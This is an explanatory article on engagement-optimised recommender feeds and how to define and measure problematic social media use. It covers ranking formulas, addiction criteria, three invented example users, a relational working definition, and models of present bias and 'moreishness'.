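# Defining and measuring problematic use of engagement-optimised recommender systems

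## What engagement-optimised recommender systems do and why their use is hard to judge

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a user from a collection too large to browse, and ranks them. The feeds on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube work this way, as do the home pages of many shops and music services. A recommender system is engagement-optimised when it picks and ranks items mainly by how much engagement it predicts they will get. Engagement here means recorded behaviour on the platform, namely clicks, watch time, likes, shares and return visits.

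*Social Media Use in Youth* (Velez, Rached and colleagues, 2026), a resource document of the American Psychiatric Association, states that about 97% of US teenagers report using at least one social media platform every day. Some users find that they cannot cut down, and some lose sleep or fall behind at school. Researchers call use problematic when a person has lost some control over it and it harms their life. A platform can record the amount of use to the second, but its records mostly don't show loss of control or harm. Much of the research tries to infer these from the amount of use, and a recurring question is whether heavy use is by itself evidence of harm.

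### How a feed is made

Companies keep the details of their systems private, but the general design is publicly known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and found that all the large platforms use much the same sequence of steps.

Automated filters first remove items that break the law or the platform's rules. Millions may remain, so a quick and fairly crude method cuts them to around 500 candidates that might interest the user. On a feed of mostly friends' posts, the candidates are whatever those friends posted recently. On other feeds, a smaller version of the main model searches the whole platform for candidates. Facebook (2021) reported that its average News Feed user had more than 1,000 eligible posts a day and that a lightweight model kept about 500 of them.

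The main model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to respond in each of several ways. A formula combines the estimates into one number. In a simple version:

score = w₁·P(watch) + w₂·P(like) + w₃·P(share)

P(watch) is the predicted probability that the user will watch the item if it appears, and P(like) and P(share) are defined the same way. Each weight w sets how much that response counts towards the score. The system sorts the candidates by score, then adjusts the mix, for instance so that one account does not fill the screen.

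Engineers train the model on past engagement, with the sole aim of predicting accurately. The platform's aims come in separately, through the weights. Thorburn and colleagues explain that "optimizing for engagement" means that the formula consists largely of engagement terms. A weight can be negative, for a response that signals annoyance, and can differ from user to user. A second algorithm can tune the weights to raise an overall figure such as retention, which is whether users come back over days, weeks or months.

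X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, which gives a rare look at a real formula. The code lists fifteen responses that the model predicts, from likes and replies to blocks and reports (X, 2026). Social Media Today gives the weights for many of them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −31 for blocking the author and −234 for reporting the post.

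An example with invented probabilities shows how these weights affect ranking. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of a repost. Ignoring other responses, its score is 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.16. A quarrelsome political post has a 4% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a reply, a 2% chance of a repost and a 0.02% chance of a report. Its score is 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.29, so it ranks above the photo. If the chance of a report rises to 0.1%, the score drops to about 0.11 and the photo ranks higher. The user's liking for the two posts affects their ranking only as far as it shows up in what the user does.

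Engagement is the main factor in real platforms' rankings, but rarely the only one. Platforms also mark down suspected spam and poor-quality news, and Facebook asks users which posts were worth their time and uses the answers when it combines its predictions. Some of these additions also serve engagement. Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm* describes a leaked company document in which the goal was to maximise time on the app and keep users coming back. TikTok's engineers proposed a daily limit on videos with the same tag, because a user who saw only one type of video would get bored and leave.

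### The feedback loop

A user's responses to the feed can quickly change what the system recommends, because they become part of the history it uses to rank posts. On X, the model takes the user's recent likes, replies and shares as its input, and X has removed every hand-written rule about which features of a post should matter. Facebook wanted its system to take into account whether a user had liked a lot of posts as recently as a minute earlier. Responses also affect recommendations more slowly, through training. Engineers use recorded responses to train the next version of the model, which then ranks the feeds that produce the next round of responses.

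A log of someone's behaviour on a recommender system is a poor guide to what they would have done, or wanted, without the system. Suppose someone with a sore knee watches a video about knee surgery to the end. The next feed has three more, and they watch two of them, partly because the videos are there. Their record now looks like that of someone with a marked interest in knee surgery. We can't tell from the record alone whether they had that interest before the feed supplied the videos, because users can respond only to what the feed has offered. The amount of use is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Past use tends to raise later use, a process called habit formation, so the hours someone spends next month depend partly on the feed they had this month.

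Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared each user's "For You" feed with the feed of accounts the user had chosen to follow. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts in line with them. The researchers' explanation is that people often engage with what angers them, and the ranking counts an angry reply as interest. The finding shows that engagement and approval can differ on a large scale, though it covers only values on one platform and doesn't show that anyone was worse off.

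Optimising over a longer horizon might fix this, since people presumably do not keep coming back to something that is bad for them. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), engineers at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, argue that chasing immediate clicks can hurt a platform in the long run. They looked for behaviour within a single visit that predicts retention. Among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, they asked what distinguished those who then became active on at least three days in each of the next two. Saving images and following chains of related ones predicted the change, but skimming a lot of material did not once the engineers allowed for how many images each person had seen.

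That measure is more discerning than a count of clicks, but success still means a rise in active days. Wang and colleagues also found that the median gap before the next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter after visits of more than five minutes than after briefer ones. They note that this link is observational, but treat it as part of a chain that leads to retention. A clinician who saw the same pattern in a patient might want to ask about it. Retention does not distinguish people who came back gladly from people who had resolved not to.

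### The features around the ranking

The ranking decides what comes next, while other features affect whether the user continues at all. Infinite scroll loads new posts as the user moves down the page, so the feed has no end. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap. Push notifications prompt people who have put the app away to return.

Ranking and infinite scroll are separate features. A platform could show posts in chronological order and still have infinite scroll, or it could rank posts and stop after twenty. Public debate often blurs this distinction by using "the algorithm" to mean the whole product. In Euronews' *'Problematic internet use' is a growing health concern, experts warn* (2026), experts warn that features designed to keep people online can fuel harmful use, but the warning may concern ranking, infinite scroll or both. Most users encounter these features together, so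 a study that compares people who have the app with people who don't cannot separate their effects. The features also overlap, as when Pinterest applies its retention method to notifications as well as to its feeds.

### Habit, addiction and the diagnostic manuals

High use means a large amount of use, with or without loss of control or harm. A habit is something a person does regularly and with little thought in response to a familiar cue, such as opening an app at the bus stop. Many habits are harmless, and a person can use an app out of habit without using it much.

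"Addiction" is a much stronger word. In Psychiatric News' *Addressing Problematic Social Media Use Requires Active Approach, Nuance* (2024), Marc Potenza, a Yale psychiatrist who studies addictions, says the behaviour must interfere with major areas of life and displace other activities, often with repeated urges or craving. Critics think people now use the word far too freely. Techdirt's *The 'Social Media Addiction' Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026), for example, criticises how readily people call habits addictions. The term "problematic use" is partly meant to avoid this dispute, because it describes a difficulty without calling it a disease.

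Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going, including how they feel and how they manage from day to day. Definitions of it also vary. Velez and colleagues define digital wellbeing as a balance between the benefits and drawbacks of being connected, and they include "minimal loss of control" in it. Loss of control then lowers wellbeing by definition, so a study that uses this definition can't test whether it does.

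No social media disorder appears in either of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 (whose current text is the DSM-5-TR) and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Gaming appears in both, although the DSM-5 lists it only as a condition for further study. Some researchers think severe cases of problematic social media use could fall under the ICD-11's residual category, "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours", according to *Problematic gaming, problematic social media use, and psychological well-being in adolescents*.

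The absence of social media addiction from the DSM does not show that it isn't real, since psychiatrists study and treat many patterns of behaviour before a manual includes them. A lawyer for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told a jury in 2026 that "social media addiction is not a thing" because the DSM does not contain it. The American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the DSM, replied in Engadget's *Meta really wants you to believe* that the absence of a diagnosis "does not mean it doesn't exist". But without agreed criteria, each research team has to choose its own questions and cut-off, and estimates of how common the problem is depend on those choices. Velez and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier studies, that put the prevalence of social media "addiction" at 17% worldwide. Recent international surveys of adolescents suggest that about one in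 ten have problematic use.

### Three people, three hours a day

Consider three invented users of the same feed, each of whom spends three hours a day on it.

Ruth is retired and watches furniture restoration videos in the afternoons. She sleeps well, sees her friends and has never wanted to watch less. When her grandchildren come to stay, she forgets about the app for a week.

Most Sundays Daniel, an electrician, decides to limit himself to half an hour a day on the app, and by Tuesday he has given up. He has deleted it four times and reinstalled it each time. His work and sleep are fine, but he loses evenings he had meant to spend on something else, and he resents it.

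Ines is sixteen and watches from eleven at night until two in the morning. She sleeps five hours, has stopped handing in homework and is failing two subjects. She has never tried to cut down, and she says she enjoys watching.

The platform's log has the same daily total for all three. Nothing in the ranking formula distinguishes them either, because each is very likely to watch the next video and so has a high P(watch). A closer look at the log would show that Ines watches at night, but a nurse who gets home from a late shift at eleven would have the same viewing pattern.

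Ruth apparently has no problem. Daniel has trouble with control, while Ines has functional impairment, meaning significant damage to sleep, work, study, relationships or another part of daily life. If problematic use requires both impaired control and harm, neither Daniel nor Ines is a clear case. Daniel's lost evenings may or may not amount to harm. Ines has never tried to control her use, so she may be fully able to do so or not able at all.

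All three users are successes on a measure of retention, but it also matters who objects to their use. Daniel objects to his own behaviour. Ines doesn't object to hers, but her parents and teachers do, and most people would think they have a point about a sixteen-year-old who is failing at school. Ruth's daughter might call three hours of furniture videos a waste of an afternoon, but that is a view about how to spend a retirement, and Ruth is entitled to a different one.

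It can also be hard to tell whether someone's use is problematic. Daniel would probably say so if someone asked him, but Ines's answers wouldn't be enough, because the order of events is unclear. The feed may be keeping her awake, or she may lie awake worrying about something else and watch videos because she can't sleep. In the second case, taking the phone away would leave her still tired, and bored as well. If the feed is to blame, the cause might be the ranking, autoplay, or simply having a phone in the bedroom. To find out, someone would have to know how she would sleep without each of these.

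Clinicians face the same difficulty. Velez and colleagues describe a sixteen-year-old with severe social anxiety, bullied at school, who spends one or two hours a day in a moderated online theatre group. They judge her use healthy, partly because her hours are limited, but also because the group supports her and two friendships have carried over into a local workshop. She would still have those friendships at three hours a day, and it is hard to see why the extra time alone should change the judgement. The speakers in Psychiatric News concluded that problems, rather than frequency, define problematic use. Potenza still urged psychiatrists to find out how much time their patients spend online. Three hours a day would be a good reason to ask both Ines and Ruth about sleep, though Ruth's answer would give no reason to ask further.

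## Choosing a definition: a fault in the user, in the product or in how the two interact

Daniel cannot keep to his own limits, and Ines is short of sleep and failing at school. The definition determines whether they have the same problem and whether a researcher would have to measure symptoms, damage, broken plans or the design of the app.

Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy, in *Alternative Models of Addiction*, describe two models of addiction that dominated much of the twentieth century. In one, addiction was a moral failure for which the addict deserved blame, and in the other it was a brain disease, caused by chronic drug or alcohol use, that left the addict no choice. Supporters of the two models disagreed about blame, but both put the fault in the user. Current definitions of problematic use have moved away from that position, some only slightly.

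### Counting symptoms

Mark Griffiths, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University, wrote the clinical definition behind the most popular questionnaire on social media addiction. Griffiths (2005), in *A "Components" Model of Addiction within a Biopsychosocial Framework*, argues that every addiction, with a drug or without one, has the same six components:

- Salience: the activity becomes the most important one in the person's life and dominates their thoughts, feelings and behaviour.
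- Mood modification: the person gets a buzz from it, or a sense of calm, escape or numbness.
- Tolerance: the person needs more and more of it to get the same effect.
- Withdrawal: the person feels bad, mentally or physically, after stopping or suddenly cutting down.
- Conflict: the activity damages relationships, work, study or other interests, or the person wants to cut down and can't.
- Relapse: after a spell of control the person returns to the old pattern, sometimes at full strength.

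Griffiths calls a behaviour an addiction only if all six components are present. Someone who stops without withdrawal, or whose pastime conflicts with nothing else in their life, probably isn't addicted, however many hours they spend on it. His rule of thumb is that "healthy enthusiasms add to life whereas addictions take away from it". Ruth's furniture videos are clearly a healthy enthusiasm by that rule. Daniel has relapse and an inner conflict, and Ines has a conflict with her schoolwork, but as far as we know, neither has close to all six components.

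Tolerance and withdrawal are concepts from the study of drugs, and how far they apply to behaviour is debatable. Griffiths reports an experiment in which both regular and occasional gamblers' heart rates rose by about 22 beats a minute while they played slot machines. Afterwards, the regular gamblers' heart rates began to fall at once, while the occasional gamblers' did not change significantly. Griffiths takes this as a sign of tolerance, because a gambler whose high fades sooner has to play again sooner. But people may simply calm down faster after a familiar activity.

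Griffiths (2017), in *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities*, answers critics who find tolerance and withdrawal hard to apply convincingly. He warns that dropping them could backfire, since more leisure activities might then qualify as addictions. He adds that very few people have all six components, but questionnaires set their cut-offs lower than six, so he thinks most published prevalence estimates are arguably inflated. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it also gives readers reason to doubt those estimates. Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Addiction Open Definition 2.0*, reply that without a drug, "tolerance" may mean only wanting to do more of something, and "withdrawal" only being reluctant to give it up. They suspect that researchers keep the terms mainly to justify the word "addiction".

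Other researchers keep the six components but divide them into peripheral criteria, which may reflect only strong involvement, and core criteria, which point to a problem. They class salience and tolerance as peripheral and most of the rest as core. Griffiths (2019), in *The evolution of the 'components model of addiction'*, replies that his definition of salience includes cravings and deteriorating behaviour, and that the questionnaires left out the negative part of that definition.

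Serenko and Turel (2022), in *Directing Technology Addiction Research in Information Systems*, use the same six symptoms but treat addiction as a matter of degree. They argue that people are not addicted just because they spend more time on social media than the average user or behave in ways others disapprove of. They also recommend writing "addiction to Facebook use" rather than "Facebook addiction", because the addiction is to an activity. Naming the activity matters when one app offers both chats with friends and an endless stream of videos from strangers.

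The ICD-11 has a shorter list for gaming disorder. The January 2026 wording, which Find-A-Code's *6C51 Gaming disorder* reproduces, has three features:

1. impaired control over gaming, for example over when to start, how long to play and when to stop;
2. increasing priority, so that gaming comes before other interests and daily activities;
3. continued or escalating gaming despite negative consequences.

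The pattern must also result in marked distress or significant impairment, normally over at least twelve months, though clinicians can accept a shorter period in severe cases. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, match this list against Griffiths's. Relapse corresponds to impaired control and conflict to functional impairment, and they find no direct counterpart for the other four components. (Increasing priority does look rather like the behavioural side of salience.)

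In *Which conditions should be considered as disorders*, Brand, Rumpf and colleagues (2022) would apply the gaming criteria to other activities, including the use of social networks, if the research meets three conditions. Several studies must show that the activity itself impairs people's lives. Theories of addiction must explain the problematic behaviour better than alternatives such as a disorder of impulse control. And there must be evidence that the behaviour involves the same psychological mechanisms as other addictions. They thought that problematic use of social networks might meet these conditions, but found that impairment was less well documented for it than for other behavioural addictions.

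A clinician using these criteria would look for lost control and its consequences, which is better than counting hours. But the criteria describe only the patient. The ICD-11 distinguishes online from offline gaming but otherwise doesn't cover which game someone plays or how its makers designed it.

### Starting from harm

Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?*, worried that researchers had begun to classify ordinary pastimes as possible addictions. Their definition starts with significant, lasting harm, whether or not the behaviour looks like drug addiction. It excludes four kinds of case: behaviour better explained by another disorder, such as depression; harm that follows from a willed choice, as it can in top-level sport; long and intense involvement without significant impairment or distress;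 and behaviour that is a way of coping.

Griffiths objects that hardly any drug users would count as addicts under these rules, because people start drinking willingly, many drink to cope, and many are depressed. Billieux and colleagues conceded part of this and narrowed the fourth exclusion to temporary coping with common stresses or losses. Someone who watches videos all night for a fortnight after a bereavement is still excluded, but someone who is still doing it two years later may not be. They kept the exclusion for willed choices, arguing that compulsion has replaced choice once a behaviour has become problematic.

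That answer works, but whether a harmful pastime qualifies then depends on whether the person could stop, and we can't tell that from the amount of harm. An athlete and an addict may both damage their health or their marriages, so a definition that starts from harm still needs a separate test of control.

It does catch people whom symptom counts miss. *Who seeks treatment for gaming?* (2025) reports on gaming patients whose self-reported symptoms were relatively mild but whose everyday functioning was substantially impaired. The paper suggests that gaming reduces their distress by letting them avoid things, while it displaces the rest of their lives. Ines, who says she enjoys watching and is failing two subjects, could be such a case. However, clinic patients are an unusual group, because someone thought they were unwell enough to be sent there.

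Ines's age further complicates the assessment. Billieux and colleagues think an assessment of a child has to establish whether the child truly cannot control the behaviour or has made a conscious choice that makes sense to the child. They point out that children of the same age differ a good deal in how much they can decide for themselves. A sixteen-year-old might stay up because the only friends who are kind to her are online at midnight. She would still lose sleep, but she would need different help from a child who cannot stop.

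### Broken plans and automatic habits

Economists mostly avoid the question of whether anyone is ill. They compare what a person does with what the person would have chosen in advance or on reflection, and the difference is the self-control gap. Daniel plans on half an hour a day and spends three hours, so his gap is

actual use − use chosen in advance = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 hours a day.

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song treat digital addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. On this approach, a strong habit alone is not necessarily a mistake, because a person can foresee and accept it.

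This definition uses the user's own standard, so nobody has to decide for Ruth how to spend her retirement. But plans aren't always wise. Daniel makes his on Sunday, perhaps when he feels more disciplined than usual, and it isn't obvious that he knows his interests better then than on Tuesday. If a friend posts from hospital on Tuesday, going over the limit may be quite sensible. The definition also misses Ines, whose life is going worst of the three, because she has never set a limit and so has no measurable gap.

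Wendy Wood and Ian Anderson, psychologists who study habit, think people often mistake a habit for an addiction. On their account, a habit forms when someone repeats a rewarded action in the same setting until the setting alone prompts it, even if the person wants nothing in particular. A researcher would measure how automatic the action is and which cues prompt it, and would try removing the cues, for instance by turning off notifications.

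Lehenbauer-Baum, Klaps and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond time spent online*, summarise Anderson and Wood's evidence that Instagram users overestimated how addicted they were. In an experiment Anderson and Wood also reported, describing frequent use as an addiction lowered users' sense of control and made them blame themselves more for overuse. Lehenbauer-Baum and colleagues also surveyed 291 adults. Those who said that warnings about social media led them to question their own use scored higher on an addiction scale, even after allowing for weekly hours. But a single survey can't show whether the warnings raise the scores or whether people who are already worried take more notice of warnings.

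The habit account seems better at explaining why Daniel opens the app than why he is still using it two hours later. It also doesn't distinguish harmful habits, such as checking a feed at every red light, from harmless ones, such as brushing one's teeth.

### Features of the product

Maèva Flayelle and colleagues (2023) start instead with the product. After reviewing research on gaming, gambling, shopping, social networks and other online activities, they proposed a taxonomy of design features that might make use harder to control. The European Commission's term "addictive design" reflects a similar approach. The idea is much older than personalised feeds. Serenko and Turel recount that two psychologists, Loftus and Loftus, argued in 1983 that video games could be addictive because rewards came at irregular intervals and in varying sizes, and because the levels grew steadily harder.

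Slot machines are the best-known case. *The Biopsychosocial Approach to Addiction* (Griffiths, 2005) lists features that designers and operators include to keep people gambling once they have started, such as a short gap between bets, frequent near misses, and lights and sounds that signal a win. A feed has some rough equivalents. The next video follows within seconds, and most videos are dull enough that a good one comes as a surprise. But the user has no stake to lose, so chasing losses has no obvious counterpart.

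Defining problematic use as a fault in the product means examining the product before its users. This is practical for a regulator, who can check for infinite scroll without waiting for users to come to harm. But a regulator can't tell from a list of features how many people are harmed, or how badly. Daniel and Ruth both have autoplay, so its presence alone can't explain any difference in how they are affected. Griffiths makes a similar point about gambling, noting that there is no precise frequency of betting at which people become addicted, because frequency is one influence among many.

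### A person, a system and a period

Griffiths remarks that many people become addicted to alcohol and hardly any to gardening, so the activity must matter, but most drinkers don't become addicted, which means the person must matter too. He sorts the causes of gambling addiction into individual ones, such as personality, situational ones, such as a comfortable arcade, and structural ones, which are features of the game, and he argues that addiction comes from all three acting together. For the structural part he borrows the term "object interaction" from Howard Shaffer, an addiction researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues. Griffiths therefore already has a relational theory of what causes addiction, although the diagnostic criteria in his six-component definition describe only the user.

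In *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll describes machine gamblers in Las Vegas who no longer cared much about winning and played to stay in "the zone", a state in which they lost track of time and forgot their worries. The industry was trying to increase "time on device", so it watched how people played and changed the machines accordingly, and people then played for longer. After a few rounds of this, it is hard to say how much of the resulting behaviour is due to the player and how much to the machine.

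Schüll cites a study by Robert Breen and Mark Zimmerman, who found that machine gamblers went from regular play to a gambling disorder in about one year, compared with about three and a half years for people who gambled in other ways. The study relied on what patients in treatment remembered, and people already likely to develop a disorder may have been drawn to the machines. Still, it compares how different systems affect similar people, and some of the machine gamblers can be compared with their own past, because they had previously gambled in other ways without problems.

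In *Ethics of the Attention Economy* (2021), Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez extended the argument to the attention economy, in which companies sell users' attention to advertisers. They argue that a company that addicts users to social media harms them in a demeaning and exploitative way, and that the business model makes this profitable. Part of their complaint is that companies use each user's own activity to work out how to keep that user. A feed adapts to each person, unlike a slot machine, which has the same design for everyone. Their argument is about what companies may do to people and does not establish how many users are addicted.

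On the relational view, problematic use is a property of a person, a system and a period together. Daniel might have no trouble with another app, or with this one next year. The period matters because excessive involvement is often transient, as it was in a five-year study of several behavioural addictions cited in *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* (2026).

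### Two counterfactual tests

The view would be of little use if it said only that everything matters. It gains some content from two tests, both counterfactual, meaning that they concern what would have happened if something had been different. Let H(i, s, t) be the severity of person i's problem with system s during period t, and let s′ be some alternative system. The contribution of s to this person's problem is

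D(i) = H(i, s, t) − H(i, s′, t).

The first test is whether D(i) is above zero for the person in question, meaning that Daniel's problem, for example, would shrink if he had a different system. The second is whether the same system also produces the problem in a fair number of other people, so that D is above zero for them too.

A peanut allergy passes the first test and fails the second. The patient gets better without peanuts, but most people can eat them safely, so it makes sense to label peanuts rather than ban them. Conversely, someone who would have stayed up watching late-night television anyway fails the first test, even if the feed is keeping thousands of others awake. A clinician mainly needs the first test and a regulator the second, which may be why they sometimes misunderstand each other.

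Both tests depend heavily on the choice of s′, so a claim that a problem depends on the system is incomplete without a stated alternative. If the alternative is no phone at all, many apps will appear to be at fault. Comparing the feed with the same posts in chronological order tests the ranking, and comparing it with a ranked feed that stops after twenty posts tests infinite scroll.

We also can't observe how Daniel would have spent the same March with a different version of the app. He could alternate between two versions, a few weeks on each, but habits from one might carry over to the other. Researchers who want the second test can instead assign versions at random and compare groups, though a group average can mislead too. If the feed worsens the problem by ten points for one user in ten and has no effect on the other nine, the average effect is one point, which someone may well call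 negligible.

Griffiths gives an example that resembles the first test. Drug use was common among American soldiers in Vietnam, and most of those who used drugs addictively there stopped on their own once they were home. The same people behaved differently in new surroundings, but the example doesn't show which change mattered, because they left the war, the people around them and the supply of drugs all at once.

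### Objections to the relational view

Placing the problem partly in the feed doesn't remove Daniel's responsibility, just as an icy road doesn't excuse a driver from slowing down, though he could still use the feed as an excuse to reinstall the app for a fifth time. Griffiths makes the same point about a definition of addiction that stresses the feeling of lost control, which leaves the individual some responsibility without placing the problem entirely in them. The view also gives Daniel more to try, since he can change the system as well as his resolve. Some care is needed, because Anderson and Wood's experiment suggests that telling people they are addicted weakens their sense of control. It doesn't show whether telling them "this feed is partly responsible" has the same effect.

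Companies might also like the view that problematic use requires a vulnerable person, because it lets them point to their millions of contented users and suggest that something is wrong with the rest. Gambling firms have long talked about "problem gamblers" in much this way. The first test rules out this argument, because a system can make a vulnerable person's life worse even if it harms nobody else. A company may also know that many of its users are sixteen. Personalisation weakens the argument further. Ruth's contentment is evidence about a stream of furniture videos that Ines has never seen. The same procedure chooses the videos for both of them, so the second test has to apply to that procedure.

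The strongest objection to the relational view is that it fits any absorbing product. A good thriller keeps people up until two in the morning, and many of them would have slept better with a worse one. The objection is correct, because if a novel counts as a "system", lost sleep can depend on it. A defender can reply that readers seldom lose control of their reading for months or fail at school because of it, and that a thriller has a last page. But these are differences in how often and how badly things go wrong, which have to be measured, so the relational view can't show in advance that feeds are worse than novels. Showing that a harm depends on a system also doesn't show that the system is bad, since people use a product more when it is better. A fair comparison needs an alternative that keeps most of what users value.

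### A working definition

Control, harm and the role of the system can each be present without the others, so the definition keeps them apart. A person's use of a recommender system is problematic over a stated period if

1. control: the person repeatedly uses the system more than they have decided to, or at times they have decided against, or tries to stop and fails; and
2. harm: the use causes significant functional impairment or marked distress.

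The system contributes to the problem if

3. dependence on the system: the problem would be smaller if the same person had a named, realistic alternative system over the same period.

Evidence for the first condition comes from a person's plans and attempts to cut down, so someone who has never tried provides no evidence either way. The second requires evidence of real distress or of damage to sleep, work, study or relationships, and some reason to think that the use caused it. The third requires a comparison between systems. A person can meet the second condition without meeting the third, though the two are easy to confuse. Ines might sleep better if she watched less, but no better if she watched for just as long with the posts in a different order.

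The definition borrows "marked distress" from the ICD-11 but not its twelve-month duration requirement, because few experiments last that long. Anyone who uses the definition therefore has to report how long the problem lasted, since two weeks of distress is weak evidence about a whole year. None of the three conditions includes the amount of use. Heavy use may help explain the harm, and it may be a reason to check whether the conditions are met, but three hours a day does not by itself meet any of them.

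Daniel very clearly meets the first condition, but the second is doubtful. His work and sleep are fine, and his resentment over lost evenings is probably short of marked distress, although he is the best judge of that and someone should ask him. If it does amount to harm, the third condition is still open. He has reinstalled the app four times, so something brings him back, but it could be his friends' posts as easily as the ranking. He might try a version of the feed that stops after half an hour's worth of videos. If he then closes it and does something else, the lack of an end was a large part of his trouble.

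Ines's use is doing her plenty of harm, but there is no evidence about whether she can control it. Someone could ask her to stop at midnight for two weeks. If she agrees, tries and fails on most nights, the first condition starts to look likely. If she manages it easily and then goes back to two o'clock because she prefers it, her use is harmful but not problematic in this sense, and her parents still have good reason to step in. The trial would also give some evidence about the second condition, since she might lie awake until two even with the phone off. It would not test the third unless she also spent some nights with a different kind of feed.

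Ruth meets neither of the first two conditions, but her use may well depend on the system. If the ranking were less accurate, she would see fewer restorations and more sofa advertisements, and she might go back to the garden.

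## Separating short-term reward from long-term wellbeing in a model of the user

The working definition requires evidence about people's plans and about damage to their lives, but a platform has records of behaviour and little evidence of either. Engineers usually infer what users want from those records by assuming that people choose what is best for them, an assumption economists call revealed preference. This works well enough for tea, since someone who has bought the same brand every week for ten years probably likes it. The assumption is less reliable when a choice brings pleasure at once and harm later.

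### Present bias

Present bias means giving extra weight to immediate rewards. In the simplest version, a person counts today's reward in full and multiplies everything later by the same factor β, which lies between 0 and 1:

value today = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is what the choice brings today, u₁ is what it brings tomorrow, and so on. (Fuller versions also discount each further day slightly, which makes no difference here.) If β is 1, there is no bias. If β is 0.5, any later benefit or harm counts half as much as it would today.

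Suppose a long evening on the app gives Daniel 4 units of pleasure on Tuesday and 6 units of regret on Wednesday, when he finds the shelves he meant to put up still on the floor. He multiplies the value of anything in the future by β = 0.5. On Sunday both the pleasure and the regret are in the future, so the evening is worth 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1 and he resolves to skip it. On Tuesday the pleasure is immediate, so the evening is worth 4 − 0.5 × 6 = +1 and he watches, even though he has learned nothing new since Sunday and his tastes are the same.

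A workmate of Daniel's has no present bias and minds the lost evening half as much as Daniel does, at 3. On Tuesday, watching is worth 4 − 3 = +1 to him, the same as to Daniel, so nobody could use Tuesday's log to tell the two men apart. On Sunday the workmate would have planned to watch, unlike Daniel, but a platform has no record of Sunday's plans unless someone asks for them.

People with present bias also differ in whether they anticipate it. Economists call people naive if they expect to keep Sunday's resolution, and sophisticated if they expect to break it and take precautions. Daniel seems to be a bit of both, since he deletes the app but still believes each week that he will keep to the half-hour limit.

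### Two feeds with the same log

Daniel makes a choice on Tuesday, even if he later regrets it, but much of the time people spend on a feed involves hardly any choice because the next video has already started. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a minute the user chose to spend is worth +0.2, and an automatic minute is worth −0.1 because the user would rather have been doing something else.

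In this example, each chosen minute is worth +0.2 and each automatic minute is worth −0.1. The same person spends sixty minutes on each of two feeds, so the log records the same total for both. All sixty minutes on Feed A are chosen, so they are worth 60 × 0.2 = +12. On Feed B, twenty minutes are chosen and forty are automatic, so they are worth 20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.1 = 0.

More generally, if someone watches for T minutes and has chosen c of them, the session is worth

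0.2c − 0.1(T − c) = 0.3c − 0.1T.

The platform observes T but not c, so for a sixty-minute session the user's net gain could be anywhere from −6 to +12. Suppose engineers test a change that adds ten minutes to the average session. The user gains 2 if those minutes are chosen and loses 1 if they are automatic, but the test shows the same ten-minute increase in both cases.

### The impulsive and the reflective user

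*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) formally models this problem. It compares a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A host who relies only on the guest's behaviour refills the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

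The platform in the model has good intentions. Its managers want only to make users happy, but all they can observe is how long each session lasts. The user has two decision processes. The impulsive one reacts to the item on the screen and nothing else, while the reflective one looks ahead. After each item, one of two things happens:

1. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive process, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
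2. Otherwise the reflective process takes over, and the user continues only if they still expect to get something out of it.

After each item, the user's real interest in the session continues with probability q and ends with probability 1 − q. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness" and q "span". An item is worth v on average while that interest lasts and nothing afterwards. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value they would have got from spending the time elsewhere.

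A session therefore has an interested part, with 1/(1 − q) items on average, and a part in which the user is merely stuck, with p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the welfare figure would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all, and both are zero. The term p/(1 − p) raises the length and lowers the welfare, so a platform that lengthens sessions by raising p makes its users worse off. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

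| Span q | Moreishness p | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If an engineer gradually raises moreishness, sessions almost double in length and then stop altogether. Sessions are longest at p = 10/11, where they average 20 items and the user's welfare is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, welfare is always zero where sessions are longest, because it keeps falling as sessions lengthen until none is left. They think this may be why people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users. The last row of the table also has sessions of 20 items, but the user's welfare there is the highest in the table.

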